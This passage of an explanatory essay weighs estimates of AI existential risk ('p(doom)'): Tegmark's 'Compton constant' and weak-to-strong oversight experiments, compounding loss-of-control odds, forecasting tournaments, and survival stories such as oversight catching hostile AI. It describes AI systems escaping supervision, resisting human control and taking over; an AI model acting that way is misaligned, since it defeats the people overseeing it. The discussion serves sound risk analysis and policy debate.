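Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a calculation like the one for the first nuclear test, in July 1945. According to a possibly apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the test because he and his colleagues had calculated that the chance of it igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation for highly advanced AI gave a 90% probability of an existential threat.

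*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark also co-authored, gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that a superintelligent system escapes human control. As a first attempt at the kind of measurement needed to estimate it, the researchers had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. The games are much simpler than real supervision, so these figures aren't estimates of the constant.

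Compton had to worry about one explosion, whereas companies may build one superintelligent system after another. If each has the same probability p of escaping, and a new one appears every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each new system carries a 1% risk (p = 1%), the chance that people stay in control falls to a half after 69 systems. That takes about 34 years if a new system appears every six months, but less than 6 years if one appears every month. At p = 10% and one system every six months, it takes just over 3 years. A regulator would therefore need to know how often new systems appear, as well as the risk per system, to estimate how long people are likely to stay in control. The formula overstates the risk if each safe system helps people to supervise the next, since p would then fall over time.

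Risks allowed under separate limits for each system or company can add up in the same way. If ten companies each ran an independent 1% risk every year, the total would be 9.6% a year. American rocket launch regulators once limited the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator could set one limit for the whole industry, but would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

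### Test results or probabilities?

Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to set limits on risk, but they don't think anyone can yet estimate the risk well enough to rely on such limits alone. They recommend using a risk limit mainly to choose a capability threshold, which is a test result that triggers extra safeguards.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a biological attack with mass casualties, and experts expect ten groups a year to try to use it for such an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop 99 groups out of 100, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. The company would set its threshold at the test score where experts think the model starts to give more help than that. Staff could then test each new model without re-estimating the probability of an attack.

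A limit on risk has some advantages over a test score chosen directly. Companies can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they don't guard heavily against one while neglecting the other. It also commits them before they have a finished model they want to sell. But it gives them a reason to produce low estimates of the risk. A company that counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are doing may also excuse its recklessness by pointing to theirs.

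By mid-2024, when Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a large disaster and focused less on how likely that was, though Anthropic planned to consider likelihood in future. The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder threshold, imposing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

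The three main American bills of late 2026 also rely heavily on testing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would make models meet government standards and would let the government limit how fast their capabilities grow.

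The emergency powers depend on a judgement about danger, which the sponsors describe in words. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a power in the SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of the FRONTIER Act had emergency orders for "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was no more specific. It asked for binding standards and independent evaluations but didn't propose how much risk the standards should allow.

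Officials who use these powers will still need to decide how much risk is too much. Two of them might agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month but disagree about whether that is serious. They couldn't get the 1% from a p(doom), because a p(doom) covers every future model. They would have to estimate the risk from this particular model with and without the order.

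### Saving, careers and children

Most people need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and when it might happen, so that they can plan around it. Jones mentions that his model can allow for other dangers by giving the future less weight. Someone deciding how much to save can use the same method.

Take a person who earns money for half of their adult life and lives on savings for the other half. Suppose that each doubling of their spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, and that S is the chance that no catastrophe happens before they retire. They should choose their savings to maximise

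ln(spending now) + S × ln(spending in retirement)

The best share of income to save is S/(1 + S), where S is 1 minus the risk of catastrophe. With no risk that is 50%, which is high because the example assumes retirement lasts as long as working life. A 20% risk lowers it only to 44%, because being poor in old age is much worse than having a little less to spend now. A 50% risk lowers it to 33% and a 90% risk to 9%. So a worker unsure whether the risk is 5% or 20% can save almost the same amount either way, but one unsure whether it is 20% or 90% has to choose between saving 44% of income and saving 9%.

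What happens if there is no catastrophe can matter just as much, and p(doom) doesn't cover it. If the 20% pessimist also sees a 40% chance that AI will make everyone so rich that private savings are useless, only a 40% chance remains that the savings will be needed, and the best share to save falls from 44% to 29%. But someone who expects AI to take their job before they planned to retire has a reason to save more.

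When someone is choosing a career, the timing of a catastrophe can matter more than its probability. Imagine three students considering ten years of medical training followed by thirty years of work. The first sees a 50% chance of catastrophe five years from now and can expect an average of 15 years as a doctor. The second also sees a 50% chance, but 35 years from now, and can expect an average of 27.5 years. The third sees a 10% chance five years from now and can expect an average of 27 years. The second and third students have nearly the same reason to study medicine, although their p(doom)s are very different. The first has the same p(doom) as the second, but might prefer a job that is rewarding from the start.

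Couples wondering whether to have a child face a similar question about timing, though they also have to decide what kind of life would be worth giving someone. If a child would otherwise live to 80, a 20% chance of catastrophe at age 10 lowers the expected lifespan to 66 years, and a 90% chance at age 60 lowers it to 62. Few couples would choose differently because of those four years. A 90% chance at age 10 lowers the expected lifespan to 17 years, and a couple young enough to wait might well decide to wait for better evidence.

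## Are the estimates reliable enough for the decisions that need them?

A government that should pause AI development if the risk is above 5% can't use an estimate of 3% without a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can give it one. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts useful. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence.

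A forecaster might look for evidence in past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they pick. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these is much evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

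A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. Theories about AI are much weaker. Some forecasts of AGI assume that it will need about as many calculations as a human brain. That assumption is a guess, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

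*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning for advanced AI, because nobody can list everything that might happen. This is a serious problem for estimating the total damage from AI, but a less serious one for estimating the probability of extinction, since humanity either survives or doesn't, however many ways each could happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. In reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of nuclear escalation. Forecasters have one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls to go on, but governments still have to judge how likely a given move is to start a nuclear war.

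### A hundred million forecasts

People who can't explain a forecast can sometimes point to their track record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't justify forecasts of extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and partly because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate very small risks.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F had the better score?

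Let ε be G's lowest forecast, 0.01. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, G loses an amount of order ε on each event where the two differ, so the average gap over all events is of order ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the average score vary by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts, so N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the gap to exceed that variation. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the gap is of order ε³ and N has to be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

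Much of that depends on F and G predicting different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, because they would get identical scores on 99 questions in 100. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. So we could in principle detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, given a long list of rare events that are similar enough to test the same skill. Nobody has such a list for AI extinction, because it lacks a reference class.

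Some leading forecasting researchers accept much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term questions that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the largest such tournament up to that point.

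### What the forecasters said

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in the risks and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They spent months trying to change each other's minds. At the end, the estimates of AI causing human extinction by 2100 were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
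|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of about eight. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the experts' upper quartile and the superforecasters' lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. They also found ordinary speculation in the written reasons for the estimates, such as an AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster and killing everyone by accident. If they had to trust one group, they would trust the superforecasters, since trained forecasters have often made better predictions than specialists.

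That preference looks less justified now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers at the time. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and neither group's members individually did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

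But these results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. People's accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so we can't yet use forecasting records to decide which estimate to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this.

Newer figures come from a panel run by the same institute. Narayanan is himself a co-author of Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts about milestones such as how much electricity AI will use. He and Kapoor favour forecasts of that kind, because people can check them. In May and June 2026 the panel also took up catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the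 median expert's probabilities of AI causing one were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's estimates of extinction risk, because many people could survive such a catastrophe. Still, they suggest that anyone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 probably also underestimated the risk, by their own standards.

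An even looser definition of catastrophe gives much higher numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. That 10% is therefore not comparable to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", which is for the death of everyone.

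### Which decisions does the spread leave open?

*High-level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* says the analysis can stop if all plausible estimates lie between two neighbouring thresholds.

The tournament's two medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, are on the same side of some thresholds in this debate and on opposite sides of others. Both are below the 5% that one writer proposed for seeking a pause, though the experts' upper quartile is above it. Both are far above the limits that aviation or nuclear regulators would tolerate. Jones's model of public spending gives a threshold above which a government should spend at least something. If a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, that threshold is 0.33%, and both medians are above it. If it would remove only a tenth, the threshold is 1.7%, so a government should spend heavily if it believes the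 experts and nothing if it believes the superforecasters.

The 2026 figures also fall on both sides of the 5% threshold, but here the difference depends on how fast AI progresses. The median expert gives 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall risk would pass 5% once rapid progress was more than 37.5% likely. Someone with that threshold would learn more from watching how fast AI improves than from another survey about extinction, and forecasters can be scored on their predictions of progress.

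Carl Shulman's view that a credible estimate would be worth billions fits with this. The spread of estimates shows that no one is close to having one, and that having one would matter for at least some large decisions.

### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop waiting for a better estimate of the risk. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that policies should surely also be helpful if the risk is high.

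In one sense the reader has nothing to worry about. If a policy is worth its cost when the risk is zero, and it doesn't increase the risk, it is still worth its cost when the risk is 50%. The trouble is that another policy may then be far better. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a government has time for only one of two laws. The first makes power grids harder to hack. It is worth 1 unit more than it costs even if AI never threatens anyone, and it removes a hundredth of the risk. The second restricts AI development, which costs 20 units and removes half of the risk. Their net benefits are:

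| Risk of catastrophe | Securing power grids | Restricting AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1.0 | −18.1 |
| 3% | 1.3 | −5.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 30.0 |

The power-grid law helps in every row, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and the restriction fails. But choosing the power-grid law forgoes 28 units if the risk is 10%, while choosing the restriction forgoes 19 if the risk is 0.38%, so a government that wanted to minimise its worst possible mistake would restrict AI. A policy that does more harm than good in a safe world can never pass the test, however much good it would do in a dangerous one. Applying the test therefore means treating the risk as zero for the decisions with the largest downsides, which is also a judgement about probability.

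One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two answers is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They use this to explain why they discuss reasons forecasts might be too high, such as worried people being more likely to take up forecasting, but not reasons they might be too low. This is a respectable political principle, but people apply it less strictly when waiting for proof could get them killed.

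The other is that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which would make the second law worse than useless. The same reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. It is possible to know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as when a doctor knows that smoking is bad for a patient but doesn't know the patient's chance of a heart attack. But the claim needs its own evidence, which is also scarce because AI restrictions have almost no track record.

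Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, asked by how much restrictions would raise the risk, and over what range of estimates the recommended policies are supposed to hold. She argues that people who reject numbers end up using words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of argument that readers misunderstand numbers too. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10% lends authority to a wild claim, but also changes his deadline from "within the next decade" to 2030.

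Hickman also thinks numbers are useful because people can revise them in public. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier at 10%. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1% chance and raises the estimate to one in a thousand, while the worrier had given it an 80% chance and goes up only to 10.2%. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies an initial risk of at least one in 100,000. Still, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the sceptic had moved from "negligible" to "small".

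Her real example is the invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before it happened, when some newspapers and magazines were still saying it wouldn't. That is good evidence for publishing probabilities about wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. It is weaker evidence for publishing probabilities of extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast against the event.

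Her defence works best if people use the probabilities to explain what they expect and what would change their minds, but it doesn't show that a minister should treat 3% as a measurement.

### Belief and Plausibility

The trouble may be that a single figure doesn't show how little evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two other quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

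Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly don't. If asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

Belief and Plausibility can help someone decide whether to take a bet. Suppose a £1 ticket pays £10 if a star comes up. It is worth buying if the chance of a star is above 10%, and the chance is at least 1/6 whatever is on the hidden sides. A ticket that pays £1.25 is worth buying only if the chance is above 80%, but the chance is at most 4/6, so nobody should buy it. If the ticket pays £4, the threshold is 25%, which lies between Belief and Plausibility. Whether to buy it then depends on the hidden sides,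 and it would be worth paying something to look at one of them. The single figure of 1/3 makes the £4 ticket look like a good bet without showing that the answer depends on sides nobody has seen.

For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C/(C + N)

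An expert with C = 25%, N = 75% and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. The first thinks they understand the problem, while the second has very little evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. A minister who hears only "25%" from each can't tell which expert has so little evidence.

The same method can also show that two groups disagree less than they seem to. In an earlier study, one group of forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another at 25%. Lohn points out that both could have a Belief of 0.05%. The first group might be 49.95% certain that there will be no catastrophe and the second only 0.15%, with ignorance making up the rest. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for their Beliefs, and their written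 arguments suggest that these differed too.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remaining probability represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If it represents certainty that nothing will go wrong, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. The rules also assume that the experts have separate evidence, but many AI experts have read the same papers.

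The method also gives no rule for how to act when Belief and Plausibility are far apart. Suppose a government would pause AI above a threshold of 5%, and Belief is 0.1% while Plausibility is 99.7%. It would do nothing if it used Belief, but pause AI if it used Plausibility. Lohn expects high Plausibility to push some policymakers towards stronger action. But the same reasoning would apply to any danger that nobody has ruled out, including the aliens in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

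### High-risk and low-risk worlds

Froolow, whose advice to funders Mo Putera praised, keeps probabilities but replaces the single figure with a distribution. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, uses Joe Carlsmith's model, in which several things must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, supposing that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives

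97.2% × 72.8% × 62.5% × 85.1% × 57.0% × 87.2% = 18.7%

The answers differed enormously, which an average doesn't show. So Froolow picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, because multiplying by the other probabilities can't raise it. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that if we don't, the danger is much greater than the average suggests.

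*Dissolving AI Risk* gives a headline estimate of 1.6%, which is based on the geometric mean of the odds, as Froolow confirmed in the forum discussion. For most decisions, the ordinary average is the right number. If a foundation thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, its probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 20%, and it should use that figure to decide what a precaution is worth. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 7%. In Froolow's simulation, the ordinary average is about 18.7%, and most of the risk is concentrated in a minority of the simulated worlds.

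A foundation that thinks the risk is either 1% or 39% would gain from learning which before it acts, like the funder who could find out how hard alignment was. It could then pay for an expensive precaution only if the risk was 39%. A foundation that was certain the risk was 20% would gain nothing from investigating further.

Froolow therefore wants funders to plan for each kind of world and to spend much more on discovering which one we live in. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety, while in a low-risk one they might treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on countries to behave sensibly and responding massively if something goes wrong. In the survey, answers about whether people could contain an AI that tried to take over separated dangerous worlds from safe ones more than any other answers did, which suggests studying that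 question first.

Froolow concedes that the method is very sensitive to links between the steps. For example, two steps might each be equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If they are unrelated, their product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time, and averages 25%. If both are always high or low together, perhaps because both depend on how hard alignment is, the product is either 1% or 81% and averages 41%. The simulation picks each answer from a different person, which removes any such link, so it may underestimate both the average risk and the share of very dangerous worlds.

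The simulation also can't test whether the survey answers are accurate. When one person answers 10% and another 90%, at least one may be wrong, and treating their answers as equally good doesn't help a funder work out which. All 42 respondents could be wrong in the same direction, and drawing their answers at random 5,000 times would not reveal it.

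## Would the probability of a good outcome be a better headline?

One alternative to p(doom) is the probability that AI turns out well. The two don't add up to 100%, because many possible futures are neither good nor catastrophic. Someone who gives 20% to extinction and 50% to a good future leaves 30% for everything in between, such as a long dictatorship or a comfortable life in a world that AI runs.

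### Where do the middle cases go?

The middle can be large, as in Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out in full. Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, with 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11% through a takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. He gave another 15% to humanity ruining its future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia or driving itself crazy. The chance of irreversible damage is therefore 22% + 9% + 15% = 46%.

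| What counts as failure | Chance of failure | Chance of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Most people die | 20% | 80% |
| AI takes over | 22% | 78% |
| Either of these | 31% | 69% |
| Any irreversible damage to humanity's future | 46% | 54% |

A journalist could accurately report that Christiano sees an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or a 54% chance, depending on how disaster is defined. He warned that his figures had about half a significant digit, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. But the gap between 80% and 54% would remain even if he were perfectly consistent.

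How a good outcome is defined can reverse a decision. Suppose launching superintelligence had Christiano's odds, and that people would live another 60 years if it went well and 40 if nobody launched. If every future without mass death counts as a good outcome, a launch is worth 0.80 × 60 = 48 years, so it looks like a good bet. But those odds include a 26% chance of permanent damage without mass death. If living in such a future is only as good as 20 years of ordinary life, a launch is worth 0.54 × 60 + 0.26 × 20 = 37.6 years, and people should refuse.

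Even the 54% isn't a probability of a good outcome, since a future can be terrible for a long time without being irreversible. A commenter on Christiano's figures imagined a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under an immortal dictator, followed by another roll of the dice. If the odds stay the same at each roll, utopia is certain to arrive eventually, but only after an average of nine reigns. The commenter thought people facing those odds should slow down and try to improve them. Raising the chance of utopia to 50% would cut the average wait from 9,000 years to 1,000, but the probability of eventually reaching a good outcome would stay at 100%.

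### Who has to tell the story?

People asked for p(doom) tend to look for a story in which AI destroys humanity. Any particular story sounds speculative, so a sceptic can point out its flaws and stop there. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity survives. The sceptic then has to say what will save us, and that story may be just as speculative.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that debates usually start by assuming humanity will survive, while this approach starts by assuming it won't. Neither assumption is evidence. A commenter on *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* pointed out that someone could equally call people who expect survival overconfident and list everything that might go wrong with each plan. Leonard Dung, another philosopher, holds that both sides need strong arguments before they can be confident, which seems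 right.

The choice of which outcome to estimate also affects the arithmetic. If a good outcome requires clearing five hurdles, each with an 80% chance, its probability is only 33%, and the same applies to a catastrophe that requires five things to go wrong. A long list of requirements makes any outcome look unlikely, so someone who has broken only one of the two outcomes into steps should be suspicious of the answer.

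Telling the success story does help people notice when it stops being plausible. Holden Karnofsky's story in *Success without dignity* has two main challenges: stopping misaligned AI of roughly human ability, and keeping AI aligned as it goes beyond that. Someone who relies on this story knows which news should worry them. One LessWrong commenter's p(doom) went up as they became less hopeful that AI would stall before reaching human level or that humanity would handle the danger unusually well. The commenter thought some especially bad futures had also become less likely, but not by enough to make up for this.

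### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, which is harder than survival over a decade. They describe four survival stories.

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. But AI may help to improve AI, and it may not need to be superintelligent to pose this threat, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. Some researchers doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this doubt is more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few millennia.

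In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large rewards and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents may not be frightening enough and large ones are less likely. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, yet there is no general ban on the things that cause it. Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up without a warning accident, as the risk of bank failures did before the financial crisis.

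In the alignment story, powerful AI has no wish to destroy humanity. It needn't love us, and could be interested only in obscure mathematics. But AI systems will need scarce resources and may resist human control. Companies also have little use for an indifferent AI, so they would keep building others. One critic objected that countries also have conflicting goals but rarely annihilate each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligence.

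In the oversight story, AI systems do want to destroy humanity, but people can always detect and disable them. Supervisors make mistakes and shutdown switches fail, so small risks add up over thousands of years, as they do in Tegmark's calculation of how long people would stay in control. Successful oversight also encourages companies to build more powerful systems, which the old safeguards may not contain.

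Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The paper works this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
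| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think that the challenges rule out the strong optimist's figures and that p(doom) is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance above 75% to get p(doom) below 5%. This calculation is useful for checking claims that p(doom) is "less than 1%".

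The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, but the optimist's probability of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.4%, a ratio of only about 3. The same disagreement therefore looks much larger when people compare probabilities of doom than when they compare probabilities of survival.

The formula is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, which is easy to forget. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no evidence either way should put the probability of doom higher than the simple calculation suggests, because the layers of safety are related. For example, a race that prevents a ban probably also leaves less time for alignment. If the first story has a 50% chance and each of the three later ones has a 30% chance once the others have failed, the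 probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.7³ = 17%, nearly three times the moderate optimist's figure.

Dung worries about the opposite error, that an estimate of doom based on survival stories will be too high if it misses any of them. Since missing a disaster story makes an estimate based on those too low, Dung proposes using survival stories for an upper bound and disaster stories for a lower bound. If someone's survival stories put doom at no more than 22% and their disaster stories add up to 9%, the probability of doom should lie between the two. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. A single p(doom) doesn't allow this check, though the bounds are still only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them.

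Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where none can seize power because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story, though they doubt they have missed much else. They also explain why many systems might be safer than one. If alignment works half the time, a single superintelligence gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. With many systems, half would side with humanity, and if they all bargained peacefully, that half might secure about half of the available resources for humanity. If the systems fought instead, humanity could easily be destroyed.

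All of this concerns survival, which is a lower standard than a good outcome. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives. They also discuss people worshipping AI as a god, or escaping to planets that don't suit AI. Vredenburgh objects that a world where everyone's life is barely worth living should count as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition leaves out such a world, but they think it is unlikely because an AI that took most of humanity's resources would probably take the rest.

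The breakdown is more useful than the total because the stories call for different policies. An official who expects oversight to work should license AI systems before release and try to prevent every accident. One who is relying on a ban has reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards, and to be ready to use an accident to win support for the ban. In the paper's example, a safety device stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI destroys humanity. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who neglected safety in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues say they favour making use of accidents but not causing them.

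### What do surveys of good and bad outcomes show?

Researchers can ask about the whole range of outcomes instead of choosing between "good" and "doom". AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers to suppose that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the question.

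In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) expected AI to go well but also saw a substantial risk of something like extinction, and a headline could describe them as either optimistic or frightened. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

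In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Because that total merges the categories, readers can't tell how much of it was extinction and how much was, say, lasting unemployment.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a more recent survey of people forecasting AI progress in 2025, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so the higher figures may be due more to who answered than to any change of mind among researchers.

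Three invented respondents show why the full range is worth having:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| On balance good | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| On balance bad | 5% | 45% | 0% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 15% |

Ada and Ben have the same p(doom), but Ada puts the probability of a good outcome at 85% and Ben puts it at 20%. Ben might want laws about jobs and the concentration of power, which would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Ada and Cleo agree on the probability of a good outcome, but Cleo thinks extinction is three times as likely as Ada does, so she has much more reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay. Replacing p(doom) with the probability of a good outcome would show that Ada and Ben disagree, but it would hide the disagreement between Ada and Cleo.

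### Existential hope

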